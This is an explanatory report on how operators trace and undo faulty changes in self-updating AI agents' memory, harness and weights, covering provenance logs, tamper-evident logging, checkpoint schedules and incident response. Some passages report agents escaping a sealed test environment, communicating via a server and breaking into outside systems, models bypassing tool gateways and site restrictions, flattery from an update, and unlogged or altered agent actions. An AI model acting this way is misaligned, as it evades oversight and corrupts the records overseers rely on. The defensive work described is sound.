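# Undoing what a deployed AI agent has learned: tracing, rolling back and removing changed behaviour

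## How a deployed agent changes, and what it means to undo a change

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, calling software tools and reading the results. Some agents stay as their makers released them, but a self-updating agent changes through use. It may write notes and read them back in later sessions, edit its own instructions and tools, or run on a model whose maker keeps retraining its weights (the numbers that training sets, and that determine how the model responds) on live use. These changes are usually the selling point, but occasionally one is wrong, and somebody has to find it and remove it from a system that has kept learning in the meantime.

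Suppose a retailer runs such an agent on its support desk. The shop accepts returns for 30 days. When one parcel arrives two weeks late, a supervisor allows the return on day 44, and the agent saves a note that returns are acceptable up to 45 days. Overnight, a routine that tidies the agent's notes merges this one with a few others into a rule that the refund window is 45 days. For the next six weeks, the agent quotes the rule to every customer who asks. It also includes the 45-day figure in its summaries of those conversations, which it reads when the customers come back. By the time an accountant notices, the figure is in dozens of records, most of which have nothing to do with the late parcel.

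The retailer is invented, but each step has a counterpart in published work. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) gave five Claude models small coding tasks in which the user told the agent to stop asking for confirmation, then examined the notes the models wrote. Depending on the model, 69 to 94% of the notes stated a standing rule. By a scoring rubric, 93% of 599 notes were broader than the instruction behind them. No attacker took part, so a filter for malicious content would have had nothing to catch.

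Merging notes does not remove the bad ones. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that IBM ships in its watsonx Orchestrate platform. The system extracts one to three lessons from each episode, merges similar lessons into guidelines, and counts the lessons behind each guideline. One guideline was wrong even though many episodes had independently produced the same lesson. It was to keep fetching pages of results until a page held fewer items than the page limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the interface returned 5 items by default, so the agent stopped after the first page and missed the rest. An engineer had to reword the guideline by hand.

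A faulty update can spread to other memories and to the agent's actions. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, built a test case with nearly the same fault as the retailer's, in which an update to a stored summary changed a 30-day refund window to 45 days. Tracing forward from that update, they found 21 affected items: five memory records and sixteen steps the agent had taken. One bad lesson can also make several related tasks fail. In an experiment described in *Hippo* (2026), three such tasks retrieved the same unsound lesson, and each failed in all eight attempts.

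### Where a change can sit

The agent state is everything that shapes the agent's next action, and any part of it can change. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) divides that state into model parameters, text that conditions the model, tools, and the workflow that connects them. It uses "self-evolving" only for agents that steer their own changes towards a goal, keep them across sessions, and need no approval for each step. This excludes an agent that only appends every conversation to a log. That definition is too narrow for repair, because a log can hold a wrong refund window just as a curated memory can. It also helps to treat the running session as a separate part of the state.

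| Place | What writes to it | How long a change lasts | Can a person read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running session | User messages, tool results, the agent's own output | Until the session ends, which can take weeks | The text, yes; the KV cache, no |
| Memory store | The agent, scheduled clean-up routines, users | Until someone or something edits or deletes the record | Usually |
| Harness | Developers, users and, in some products, the agent | Until the next edit | Yes, as text or code |
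| Adapter | A training run | Until the operator detaches or retrains it | No |
| Full weights | A training run | Until the operator loads other weights | No |

A running session holds more than the transcript. When the transcript grows too long, the software replaces older turns with a summary that the model writes. The session may also hold plans for tool calls that the agent has not yet made. It also includes the KV cache, the stored intermediate results that let the model continue without reprocessing earlier text. Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Forgetting Without Restarting* that always-on personal agents run for weeks at a time, so a change confined to one session may still last for weeks. Deleting a record from storage does not remove it from a session that has already read it, so a support agent with a chat still open will keep quoting 45 days.

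The memory store consists of records that the software keeps outside the model and reads back into later sessions. In the coding agent Claude Code, automatic memory is on by default, according to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*. The agent saves corrections and preferences as plain text files, and each new session loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of their index. Anyone with access can edit the files, which stay until the user or the agent deletes them. The software deletes old session transcripts after a set period, so a note may remain after the conversation that would have explained it is gone. A scheduled process can also rewrite memories outside the conversation. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced one called "dreaming", which goes through past sessions and rewrites stored memories, either automatically or after a person has reviewed the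 changes.

Reading a note is of limited help in predicting whether an agent will act unsafely on it. Liang and colleagues found that how broadly a note was worded did not consistently predict how often this happened.

The harness is the text and code around the model: prompts, tool definitions, skills, routing and settings. A skill is a folder with an instruction file, sometimes with scripts, that the agent loads when a task seems to match its description. Developers write skills by hand, but Nous Research's *Hermes Agent*, an open-source agent, also creates skills on its own and revises them during use. *GitSkills* (Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model selects skills probabilistically, with no compiler to check the selection. A person who finds a bad skill can't tell from the file alone which past tasks it influenced. In the paper's collection, 50.5% of the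 skill files are byte-for-byte duplicates of another file, and correcting one copy doesn't correct the others.

Training can put the change into the model itself. An adapter is a small set of trained parameters added to a model whose main weights stay fixed. The operator can detach it and get the original model back, but loses everything the adapter had learned. Retraining the full weights leaves no separate part to detach. In both cases the change is stored as numbers, so a person can't find a learned rule about refunds, for example, by reading the file.

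An operator who kept a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights, can load it to restore the earlier model exactly. Removing one change while keeping later ones is harder, because each round of training starts from the weights the previous round produced. Lin and colleagues' claim that weight changes, unlike edits to text, "cannot be precisely rolled back" holds for this second task but not for restoring a checkpoint.

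### Three remedies and what they cost

Rollback means restoring a whole earlier state. The retailer would load a snapshot, a saved copy of the memory store from before the late parcel, and lose everything else the agent had learned in the six weeks since. That loss can be considerable. Jayaram and colleagues tested their guidelines on AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps, where the model DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 79.8% of tasks without memory and 89.3% with the full set of 191 guidelines. Of those guidelines, 144 rested on a single lesson each. When the team compressed the set to twelve rules, the gain shrank from 9.5 percentage points to 2.9. So most of the value lay in one-off lessons, which nobody could rewrite by hand after a rollback.

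The most extreme option is to wipe the store completely. Wang and colleagues tried this on 150 test cases with known faults, and it led to a correct answer in only 41% of them. In the refund case, the wipe also removed the order history the agent needed to answer at all.

Selective repair removes the faulty record and whatever depends on it, and keeps the rest. The operator needs a provenance log, which shows the inputs and earlier records that each memory, claim or action came from. The risk is that the repair misses something that depends on the faulty record. Wang and colleagues' method followed such a log and reached a correct answer in 85.3% of the cases while keeping every sound memory. But when they used the repaired store again, the fault came back at a rate of 26.6%. A rival method, in which a language model judged what to remove and what to rerun, recovered fewer answers (77.3%)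 but had a recurrence rate of 12.1%, and it used more than twice as many tokens. Both methods were tested under favourable conditions, since someone had already identified the faulty records and the log was available. Real logs are less complete. Jayaram and colleagues found that an earlier version of their merging step had silently dropped every provenance field that was not on a fixed list. If a merge discards the link between the 45-day rule and the ticket it came from, a repair cannot trace one to the other.

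Unlearning means changing a trained model's weights so that the model behaves as if it had not learned the chosen material. The thorough way is to retrain from a point before the material went in. Methods that use less compute train the existing model a little further to suppress what it learned, but they may not remove it completely. If the retailer's conversations had gone into a training run, a model treated this way might answer "30 days" to a direct question and still approve a return on day 40.

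None of the three reverses the agent's effects on the outside world, such as refunds the retailer has already paid. Wang and colleagues say their method cannot reverse external actions of this kind.

### The twin that never had the experience

The same standard applies to all three remedies, and Yao and colleagues define it using a hypothetical twin of the agent. The twin starts out identical and has all the same experiences except the faulty one. The repair has worked if nobody could tell the repaired agent from the twin by its behaviour after the repair.

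The comparison makes the drawbacks above easier to see. After a rollback, the agent is behind its twin, which kept learning through those six weeks. After a selective repair that missed one summary, the agent still has a 45-day figure that the twin never wrote. An unlearned model can keep traces of the rule and also be worse than before at some unrelated skill. Telling the agent to ignore the 45-day rule leaves the rule in place, so the repair lasts only as long as the agent obeys.

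The operator still has to decide whether the twin should be one that never handled the late parcel or one that handled it and wrote an accurate note. The retailer would presumably want the accurate note, since the exception did happen and the customer may write again. That works if the fault lay in how the note was written, but even an accurate record can mislead an agent. Liang and colleagues gave some agents the raw transcript of the harmless session instead of a note, and Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 then skipped a required check in 10 to 60% of high-stakes episodes, compared with less than 1% with no memory. Notes usually did more damage than transcripts.

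The twin is also partly fictional, because a customer who heard "30 days" would have replied differently, and the twin's later conversations would have changed too. Yao and colleagues delete only the faulty item and keep all the other inputs as they were, and there is no obvious alternative.

For recorded text, the operator can build the twin by loading the last saved state from before the ticket and rerunning the recorded inputs without the faulty one. This requires complete logs, tools that return the same results as before, and fixed randomness in the model's output. The operator can then compare the twin with the repaired agent record by record. Comparing behaviour is less precise, because even identical agents can differ. Jayaram and colleagues ran identical configurations with randomness nominally switched off, and about 32 of 168 tasks, nearly a fifth, still changed from pass to fail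 or the reverse, although the total score barely moved.

Removal is harder to verify when the agent's weights have changed. The operator could create a twin by retraining from an old checkpoint without the offending conversations, but unlearning exists to avoid that expense, so an operator who resorts to it will usually have no twin to compare against. Inspecting the weights doesn't help much either, because each batch of training data shifts a great many parameters slightly, the next batch starts from the shifted values, and no single parameter holds the refund rule. The operator can still question the model, but a model that passes a thousand questions may fail the next. This is why Yao and colleagues regard exact removal as attainable for a session's recorded state, and call approximate unlearning of weights notoriously hard to verify.

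### Which kinds of self-updating are in use

Changes to memory and skill files are common in 2026. Destefanis and colleagues counted 3,797,117 skill files in 282,200 public code repositories in July, nine months after Anthropic introduced the format. Private repositories hold more. It is not known how many of these files agents wrote themselves. Most skills change little after they are created. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tracked the edit histories of 84,200 skills and found frequent revision only in a small subset, mostly complex skills tied closely to one software project.

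Some business products now include memory too. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* lists Netflix and Rakuten among the feature's users, and Rakuten credits it with cutting first-pass errors by 97%. Anthropic published that figure to promote its own product, but it suggests why a company might hesitate to switch the learning off. *Kore.ai launches Autoloop to keep tuning enterprise AI agents* (Riley, 2026) reports that the software firm launched a product in October 2026 that keeps tuning companies' agents after they go live. Dreaming was still a research preview when Anthropic announced it in May.

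Retraining on live use is rarer. The clearest commercial case is Cursor, a maker of coding tools. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that Cursor ships a retrained model as often as every five hours. Most companies seem not to change the weights. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the builders of 86 deployed agents and found that 70% prompted off-the-shelf models without tuning any weights, and that 79% relied on prompts written by hand. Data collection relied on the researchers' professional networks and ended in November 2025, so the percentages are at best a rough guide to current practice.

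Other ways of writing experience into weights are still at the research stage. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that extracts lessons from users' sessions and trains them into the model's weights. *CLaaS* (Fallah and three co-authors, 2026) offers continual weight updates as a service. On its test task, the updated models forgot less than models given the same experience as text in the prompt. Laboratories have also built agents that rewrite their own code and models that edit their own weights.

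## What to record and save before anything goes wrong

By the time the retailer's accountant notices the wrong refunds, the relevant events are six weeks old. Someone has to find out when the agent began quoting 45 days, why, and which other records contain that figure. Asking the agent won't help much, because its memory holds the merged rule but not the steps that produced it. The answers have to come from records the operator arranged to keep before the late parcel arrived.

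### What an investigator needs

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts methods from aviation and other safety-critical fields to work out what information an analyst needs after an agent causes harm. The cause may lie in how developers built the system, in the circumstances of the task, or in how the agent handled it, such as overlooking an input. To confirm or rule out each cause, the analyst needs all inputs and outputs of the model and the software around it, along with the model's written reasoning. The paper also lists the exact version and settings of the system, a log of changes between versions, and details of each tool, including its state before and after the agent used it.

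A GPT-4o update shows why change logs matter. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made the model flatter users excessively. The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI suspected that the combination caused the flattery, but the cause was not obvious even to the company that had made the changes.

Ezell and colleagues treat the system's design as fixed from one use to the next. They list stored data only as information that a tool holds for personalisation. An agent that rewrites its own memory, tools or weights needs fuller records.

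| Record | What goes into it | What the retailer could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Version record | Weights, prompts, tool definitions and settings under one identifier | Which version of the agent served a given customer |
| Session log | Model inputs and outputs, tool calls and results | What the agent had read before it quoted 45 days |
| Memory log | Every write, edit, merge, deletion and read | When the rule appeared and which sessions loaded it |
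| Provenance record | The sources and parent records of each memory | That the rule came from the late parcel |
| Training record | Data, reward code and settings for each weight update | Whether the 45-day conversations reached the weights |
| Evaluation record | Test results for each version, task by task | Which version last gave the right answer |

The parts of the version record should be kept together because the agent's behaviour depends on their combination. An operator who restores last month's prompt alongside this week's tool definitions is running an untested agent. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities* recommends recording a number, a description of the change, the author and a link to test results for each version. It also advises teams to name one version as the known-good baseline, since the previous version may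 have been released only an hour earlier and never proved stable. Every session log should include the identifier of the version that ran the session. If the model belongs to an outside provider, the operator can't save the weights, and can only record the exact version name and hope the provider keeps serving it.

An ordinary memory store keeps only the current text of each record. The memory log has to be append-only, meaning that software can add entries but can't change or remove old ones, so an edit appears as a new entry and the old text survives. Some memory systems, such as ChronoMem, already work this way and commit a new version on every write. The log should also record reads, because without them the retailer would have to treat every session since the faulty write as suspect. *Delivered, Not Used* (2026), a paper on evaluating agent memory, describes a recording interface that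 links each memory that reaches the model to the model call that received it and the step that followed. The interface also records when software withdraws or rewrites text the model could see, so that an analyst can reconstruct each request.

The system has to record a memory's provenance when it writes the memory. Without that record, a reviewer can later examine only the memory's text and not the evidence behind it, as the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) points out. *MemLineage* (2026) describes a format in which each entry has an identifier, a writer (a user, an agent, a tool or an outside party), a time and a trust level. The entry also has a hash of the source data, a short fingerprint that changes if the data change, and a hash of the prompt at the time. It lists the parent entries it came from, with a weight for each, and a digital signature covers all these fields. In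 the retailer's case, the entry for the merged rule would name the day-44 note as a parent, and the note's entry would contain the hash of the ticket. The software that merges memories must copy these links into the merged entry, which an earlier version of IBM's merging step failed to do.

A memory's record can have every field filled in and still omit real sources, because the model that writes the memory may cite only part of what it used. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, examined 400 memories that two systems had written from long conversations. When a memory's citations did not support it, they searched the earlier conversation for up to twelve more passages. These passages supplied the missing support in about 60% of such cases. Roughly a fifth of all the memories remained unsupported. Language models judged the support, so the percentages are approximate. A repair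 that follows only the citations could miss an input that shaped the memory, so the operator should keep the whole earlier history, cited or not.

If live use also feeds training, each update to the weights needs its own record. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) recommends linking every training run to the exact dataset version, human feedback and reward models it used, and to the approvals for using the data. The record should also include the reward code, the program that scores the model's attempts during training. A bug in that code can teach the model a bad strategy from good conversations, and an investigator who had only the conversations would find nothing wrong. Rerunning an update also requires the order of the examples, the random seeds and the training settings. At Cursor's pace of up to one new model every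 five hours, software has to collect all this automatically.

The operator needs to record the versions of both the test and the agent with each test result. A total score can hide changes in individual tasks, as it did in Jayaram and colleagues' identical runs, so the operator also needs task-by-task results from several runs to tell a real change from chance. The test transcripts are worth keeping too, because an investigator may want to search them for a behaviour that nobody was scoring at the time.

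### Protecting the log from the agent

Many agents can run commands and edit files, so they may be able to alter their own logs, by accident or in pursuit of a task. The usual protection is a hash chain. The logging software stores each entry's hash in the next entry, so an old entry that has been changed no longer matches its stored hash. Somebody who controls the whole file could recalculate the chain, so an outside party should hold a copy of a recent hash. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for sealing records of agent runs, traces a related technique to 1999. With that technique, nobody can alter entries from before an intrusion without being detected, even on a machine the operator no longer trusts.

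A hash chain can't show that log entries were true or complete when they were written. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding agent. They then altered aider's harness so that it left out a reply from the model in 14 runs and inserted a made-up sentence in 14 others. The chain verified in all 28 runs. They also found gaps in logs that nobody had tampered with. When a model sends several tool calls at once, the coding harness SWE-agent rejects the reply, asks for a single call, and logs neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 SWE-agent runs, 19 logs were missing calls that the model had made.

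Dai and colleagues asked language models to spot logs with one altered entry, and the model with the fewest false alarms caught 49% of them. The test environment also kept a second log, outside the harness, of what passed between the harness and the model. Comparing the two logs in both directions worked much better, exposing 64 of 66 alterations with no false alarms on 84 intact logs. None of the sixteen agent frameworks the team checked kept a log that an outsider could verify without trusting the software that wrote it.

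Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, prove why a second log is necessary. Suppose the agent's own log is the only evidence that it obeyed a policy. The agent may have obeyed throughout, or it may have done all the same things and also taken one forbidden action that it did not log. The records would be identical in both cases, with valid signatures, so no method of reading them could tell which happened. An independent record can reveal the missing action, as in the paper's example of an agent whose signed log lists three emails while the company's mail gateway shows four.

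The retailer's payment system already keeps an independent record of refunds. Matching every payment to a logged decision, and every logged refund to a payment, would show what is missing from either record. Memory writes need an independent record too. The agent could change its memory through a separate service, which logs each change on a machine that the agent has no credentials for. This works only if the agent has no other way to change its memory. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) tested a gateway that approves or blocks agents' tool calls. When two agent products kept their built-in file, shell and web tools switched on, the model used those tools and bypassed the gateway.

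### Keeping logs without keeping everything about the customer

Complete logs contain whatever customers wrote, so keeping them for a long time is a privacy risk. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. With a 30-day limit, the retailer would have lost the late-parcel conversation 12 days before the accountant noticed anything. Ezell and colleagues suggest that operators set a default period, extend it if an investigation begins, and start with a longer one for riskier uses such as financial decisions. An extension can't recover logs that were deleted before anyone noticed a fault, so a self-updating agent needs a long default period. Where the law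 sets a minimum, the default can't be shorter than that.

Encryption eases the conflict somewhat. Kodathala's gateway encrypts the content of each log entry. When a person asks for deletion, the software clears the content but leaves the row in place, so the hash chain still verifies. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) also describes a log that encrypts content by default and lets the operator disclose single events. If the rows keep their provenance links, an investigator could still see after a deletion which entry the 45-day rule came from and when it was recorded, and could remove whatever came from that entry. But nobody could replay the conversation or work out how the agent had misread it.

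Deletions also have to cover saved copies. If a customer asks in July for their personal data to be deleted, a June snapshot of the memory store that contains the data would bring it back when restored. The operator can keep a list of deletions that identifies the records without repeating their content, and apply it again after every restore.

### What a checkpoint contains and how long to keep it

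Text memories are small, so an operator can save a snapshot every night, or at every write, without using much storage. Model weights are much larger. For a model with 8 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, the weights take up 16 GB, and a copy of them is enough to put the model back into service.

Resuming training exactly where it stopped takes more. Training makes many tiny adjustments, and two-byte numbers are too coarse to register some of them, so the software often keeps a second copy of the weights in 32-bit numbers, at four bytes each. This is the master copy. The widely used optimiser Adam, the algorithm that decides the adjustments, also keeps two running averages for every parameter. One average, or moment, is of the recent gradients, which indicate which way to adjust the parameter and how strongly. The other is of their squares. At four bytes each, the total becomes:

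8 billion × (2 + 4 + 4 + 4) bytes = 112 GB

The random seeds, the position in the training data and similar details take up almost no extra space. An operator who saved only the 16 GB of weights could still train the old model further, but the optimiser's running averages would restart from zero and training would not follow its original path.

An adapter needs a small fraction of this storage. One with 40 million parameters, 0.5% of the full model, takes 80 MB if saved only for use and 560 MB if saved with the same training data. The operator also needs one copy of the main weights.

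How many checkpoints to keep depends on how long faults go unnoticed. A checkpoint is useful only if it predates the fault, so the oldest one has to be older than the longest delay the operator expects. If somebody notices a fault after *D* days, and the saved checkpoints from that period are *g* days apart, a rollback discards up to *D* + *g* days of learning. Losing an extra week would be serious for a two-day-old fault but minor for a six-month-old one, so the operator can thin out checkpoints as they age.

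The retailer's fault took six weeks to surface. Suppose the retailer trained an 8-billion-parameter model every five hours and wanted good coverage for faults up to four times as slow, with a few older checkpoints in case of something slower still. A schedule might look like this:

| Age of checkpoint | What to keep | Number | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 week | Every version, with optimiser data | 34 | 3.8 TB |
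| 1 to 6 weeks | One a day, with optimiser data | 35 | 3.9 TB |
| 6 to 24 weeks | One a week, weights only | 18 | 0.3 TB |
| 24 weeks to 2 years | One a month, weights only | 18 | 0.3 TB |

This comes to about 8.3 TB, compared with roughly 390 TB for keeping every full checkpoint for two years. With the adapter above, the same schedule would take about 42 GB plus the main weights.

The thinning should never delete the current known-good baseline, however old it is. Checkpoints also can't replace missing inputs. Replaying from a ten-week-old checkpoint requires every relevant input from those ten weeks, so an operator who deletes session logs and training batches after 30 days can load the checkpoint but can't rebuild what the agent should have learned since.

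The delay is the least reliable number in the calculation. An established operator can estimate it from past incidents, but a new one has none to draw on. Ojewale and colleagues argue from two invented cases, a bank's mortgage assistant and a tool that drafts doctors' notes, and in both the fault surfaces months after release. A delay of months seems a sensible starting assumption for errors that look like normal service to the customer.

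### Testing whether a change can be undone

An operator can also make reversibility a condition of accepting a change. Sah, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *EvoUndo*, describe a method for changes that an agent makes to its own harness. For each change, a language model writes the change itself, a program that captures the old values, and a program that undoes the change. Software then runs a round trip:

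1. The capture program records the values that the change will overwrite, and whether each one existed.
2. The software applies the change and keeps a receipt for anything new that it opens, such as a network connection.
3. The undo program runs on the changed harness, using the captured values and the receipt.
4. The software compares the result with the original state.
5. It repeats the round trip from a range of other starting states.

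In symbols, if *s* is the original state, the recovered state is

*ŝ* = *u*(*m*(*s*), *w*(*s*), *R*(*s*))

where *m* is the change, *w* the capture program, *R* the receipt and *u* the undo program. The change passes in that state if *ŝ* matches *s*.

Suppose the agent raises a timeout from 30 seconds to 60. The changed harness contains only the 60, so the undo program can't restore the 30 unless the capture program saved it. The test varies the starting state to catch undo programs that always write 30. Such a program would pass when the timeout started at 30, but it would be wrong for a harness whose timeout had been 45, or for one that had no timeout, where the undo program should delete the setting.

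The comparison covers the whole modelled harness. The model lists the parts its change affects, and those parts are compared using rules suited to each type of data. For example, file contents must match but time stamps need not. Everything else must be identical. Because the model could omit an affected part, the software also tracks the effects independently and rejects the change if the list is incomplete. In a test, it flagged all 300 deliberately incomplete lists and none of the 300 complete ones.

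To be accepted, a change must pass from all ten development states, whose results the model can use to improve its undo program. It must then pass from at least 19 of 20 hidden states similar to these, and from at least 19 of 20 hidden states with a different structure, such as unfamiliar nested settings. The figure of 19 comes from a standard approximation for the lower end of a 95% confidence interval, which has to reach 0.85:

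*p* − 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/20) ≥ 0.85

Here *p* is the share of successes. With 19 successes the left side is 0.854, and with 18 it is 0.769. The approximation is crude for so few trials. With 20 successes, for example, it gives a lower limit of exactly 1, which wrongly implies that failure is impossible. Sah and colleagues rescored the results from the two hidden sets combined, using a better interval, and no decision changed.

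The open model gpt-oss-120b attempted 600 tasks once each. It produced 478 useful changes, of which 197 (41%) failed the undo test. The failures depended heavily on what the agent was changing. Of 100 tasks on simple settings, none produced a useful change that failed the undo test, compared with 75 of 100 tasks on middleware, the ordered chain of small programs that each request passes through.

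Sah and colleagues gave the model up to four attempts to rewrite the capture and undo programs, with four styles of feedback from the test, but this rescued none of the 197 changes. Regenerating the programs from scratch without feedback rescued six. Similar feedback had repaired up to 117 of 120 undo programs that the researchers had broken on purpose. The researchers knew that the available commands allowed a working undo in those 120 cases, but this was apparently not true for most of the natural failures, since a fixed program that could see the original state built a working undo for only 48 of the 197. After the researchers added commands for restoring middleware order, event listeners, files and network connections, the fixed program succeeded on 191.

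The language model did much better with the added commands. Exact diagnostics, which list the parts of the state the undo failed to restore, helped mainly when the model had only the original commands.

| Undo commands | General feedback | Exact diagnostics |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 0 of 197 | 38 of 197 |
| Extended set | 180 of 197 | 167 of 197 |

All 38 rescues with the original commands were among the 48 changes for which those commands were enough. With both improvements together, gpt-oss-120b did slightly worse than with the extended commands alone. A smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, did not show this drop when tested on 96 of the tasks. It also gained less from the extended commands. With general feedback, it managed 18 of 48 changes that needed them, compared with 47 for gpt-oss-120b.

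Testing on varied states turned out to be important. On 300 new tasks, Sah and colleagues varied the number of development states, then tested the result on 100 hidden states. With two development states, 17% of the changes that passed failed on the hidden states. With twenty, none did, but the number of changes that passed both tests fell from 149 to 105, because the stricter test rejected more good undo programs as well as more faulty ones.

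A much simpler method did better still. It saves the old values of whatever a change touches and writes them back when needed, so a model doesn't have to write an undo program. Sah and colleagues tested how well each method could undo an earlier change while keeping a later one. When the two changes touched different parts of the harness, the simple method succeeded in all 300 cases and EvoUndo in 243. When both touched the same part, the simple method succeeded in 159 cases and EvoUndo in 131. EvoUndo never succeeded where the simple method failed. Restoring a full snapshot never succeeded, because it also erased the later change. For prompts, settings and other state that software can copy, an operator should save the old values first and use the round trip to check that restoring them works. Generated undo programs may still be useful for things that software can't simply copy back, but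 the experiment did not show this.

The harness in these tests was a simulation, without outside services or other companies' systems. The test also covers only the final state, so an undo program that briefly switched off a security check and then switched it on again would pass. A fully reversible change can still be bad. If the retailer's agent had changed a refund setting from 30 days to 45, the change would have passed the undo test, because the 30-day setting is easy to restore.

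### Filtering updates before they are stored

Other controllers test whether an update is good. *The Past Is Prologue* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes one called Janus, which decides whether to accept a new version of an agent's memory or keep the old one. Testing every update would be slow, so Janus first converts each version into a list of numbers and checks the direction of the change. If it differs sharply from the direction of recent updates, Janus tries both versions on about 25 earlier tasks and keeps the one that scores higher. They are a mix of representative tasks, recent tasks, and tasks where the choice of memory has changed the answer before. In one case, Janus rejected a new memory that scored 25% on these tasks, compared with 58% for the old one.

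Across six sets of questions and programming tasks, Janus raised average accuracy by 2.7 to 4.6 percentage points, depending on the model and the memory method. The gain is sensitive to settings such as the number of test tasks. On one set of science questions, Janus raised accuracy from 73.4% to 81.5%, but only to 74.9% when Chen and colleagues used five fewer test tasks and to 76.9% when they used five more. Janus also lets an update through untested if it continues in the usual direction. It needs tasks with known answers, which a support desk may not have, and it would have stopped the 45-day rule only if those tasks had included a return between day 31 and day 45.

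Checking a new memory against the conversation it came from needs no such tasks, but current models do it poorly. In Liu and Zhao's tests, three models used as checkers accepted 59 to 89% of the unsupported memories, depending on the model and the method. Showing them more of the history helped them keep valid memories, but it made two of the three more likely to accept unsupported ones.

A filter can block some bad updates, but many will still get through. The memory log should include the filter's decisions, along with the rejected updates and their scores. If a similar rule later gets past the filter, an investigator can see when the agent first proposed it and which test failed to stop it the second time.

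## The first response: stop the learning and keep the evidence

When the accountant reports the wrong refunds, the retailer's first thought may be to load an old copy of the agent's memory. But the agent is still writing summaries that contain the 45-day figure, and the routine that merges its notes will run again tonight. Loading the old copy now could also erase the only evidence of what went wrong. A safer order is:

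1. Stop updates to memory and weights.
2. Limit what the agent can do.
3. Copy its current state, including open sessions.
4. Restore service from an older version.

Stopping the updates comes first because it is quick, destroys nothing, and is barely noticeable to customers. The retailer has to pause the nightly merge, any training on customer conversations, and the scheduled deletion of old logs. Updates should be blocked in the memory store and the training system, because an agent told not to save notes may save them anyway.

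Logging has to continue, and the retailer should check that it does. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting, meant only for internal use, that stopped filters from blocking dangerous messages and from logging what they flagged. About 50,000 contractors had access under this setting. Afterwards, nobody could find the flagged messages without going back to the raw transcripts.

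The next step is to take away tools that have lasting effects, such as those that issue refunds, by revoking the agent's credentials at each service. If the agent is doing serious damage, this step should come first, even if a few more bad notes reach memory in the meantime. Delay can add to the damage because an agent can follow one wrong decision with further actions based on it, according to an engineer cited in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026).

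The copy should contain the memory store with its history, the harness, the weights or their exact version name, and every open session. Sessions are the most urgent because their contents may disappear when the software stops, so the operator should pause them and then copy their text and any planned tool calls. The KV cache may be too large to keep, but the same model can recompute it from the exact text it read. The operator should record a hash of each copy and store the copies where no agent can reach them.

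### What an early restore destroys

Suppose the retailer's engineer skips these steps and loads the old snapshot over the live memory store. The 45-day rule disappears, along with the summaries that repeated it. Unless a separate log survives, nobody can tell which ticket produced the rule or which customers heard it. Restarting the software also ends the open chats, including some where the agent may have just promised a refund. The merging routine hasn't changed, so the next exception could produce the rule again.

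Responders need to understand the evidence, not just save it, before service resumes. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in an environment meant to be sealed off from the internet. Some agents used Artifactory, a server that supplied them with software packages, as a message board. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents' activity brought the server down on July 4. The next day, responders found signs that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. They took the server offline, saved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials.

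That was the right order, but OpenAI had a rebuilt server running early on July 6 and resumed the tests on July 7. The people leading the response did not yet know about the message board or see why the agents' communication mattered. The rebuild closed the route the agents had used to gain control, but they found others. They reached the internet within 47 hours of the rebuild and started a new message board later that day. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

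### Shut down, run read-only or serve an older version

The operator has three main ways to contain the fault during the investigation. The choice depends on how severe the harm is, whether it is reversible, and how much users rely on the agent.

| Choice | When it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down | Harm is severe or irreversible, or users can manage without the agent | Users lose the service |
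| Run read-only | Harm is mild or people can catch it, and users need the agent's recent memories | The fault is still there |
| Serve an older version | The fault is serious, users need the service, and a known-good state exists | The agent loses recent learning, and the older version may already have the fault |

A read-only agent can consult its memory and answer questions, but it can't save anything, feed a training run or take actions with lasting effects. The retailer's agent would still quote 45 days, so a person would have to check its answers about returns. A temporary instruction can reduce the harm, as one did while OpenAI was rolling back the flattering GPT-4o update.

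Serving an older version requires a guess, because nobody knows yet when the fault began. The known-good baseline is therefore safer than the latest snapshot. The older version should run with learning switched off, and in a separate place so that it doesn't overwrite the current state. This is probably the best option for the retailer, because each wrong refund costs little and customers still need support. Refunded money is hard to get back, so staff could approve refunds by hand until the investigation is over.

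An operator can also withdraw only the permission that caused the trouble. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

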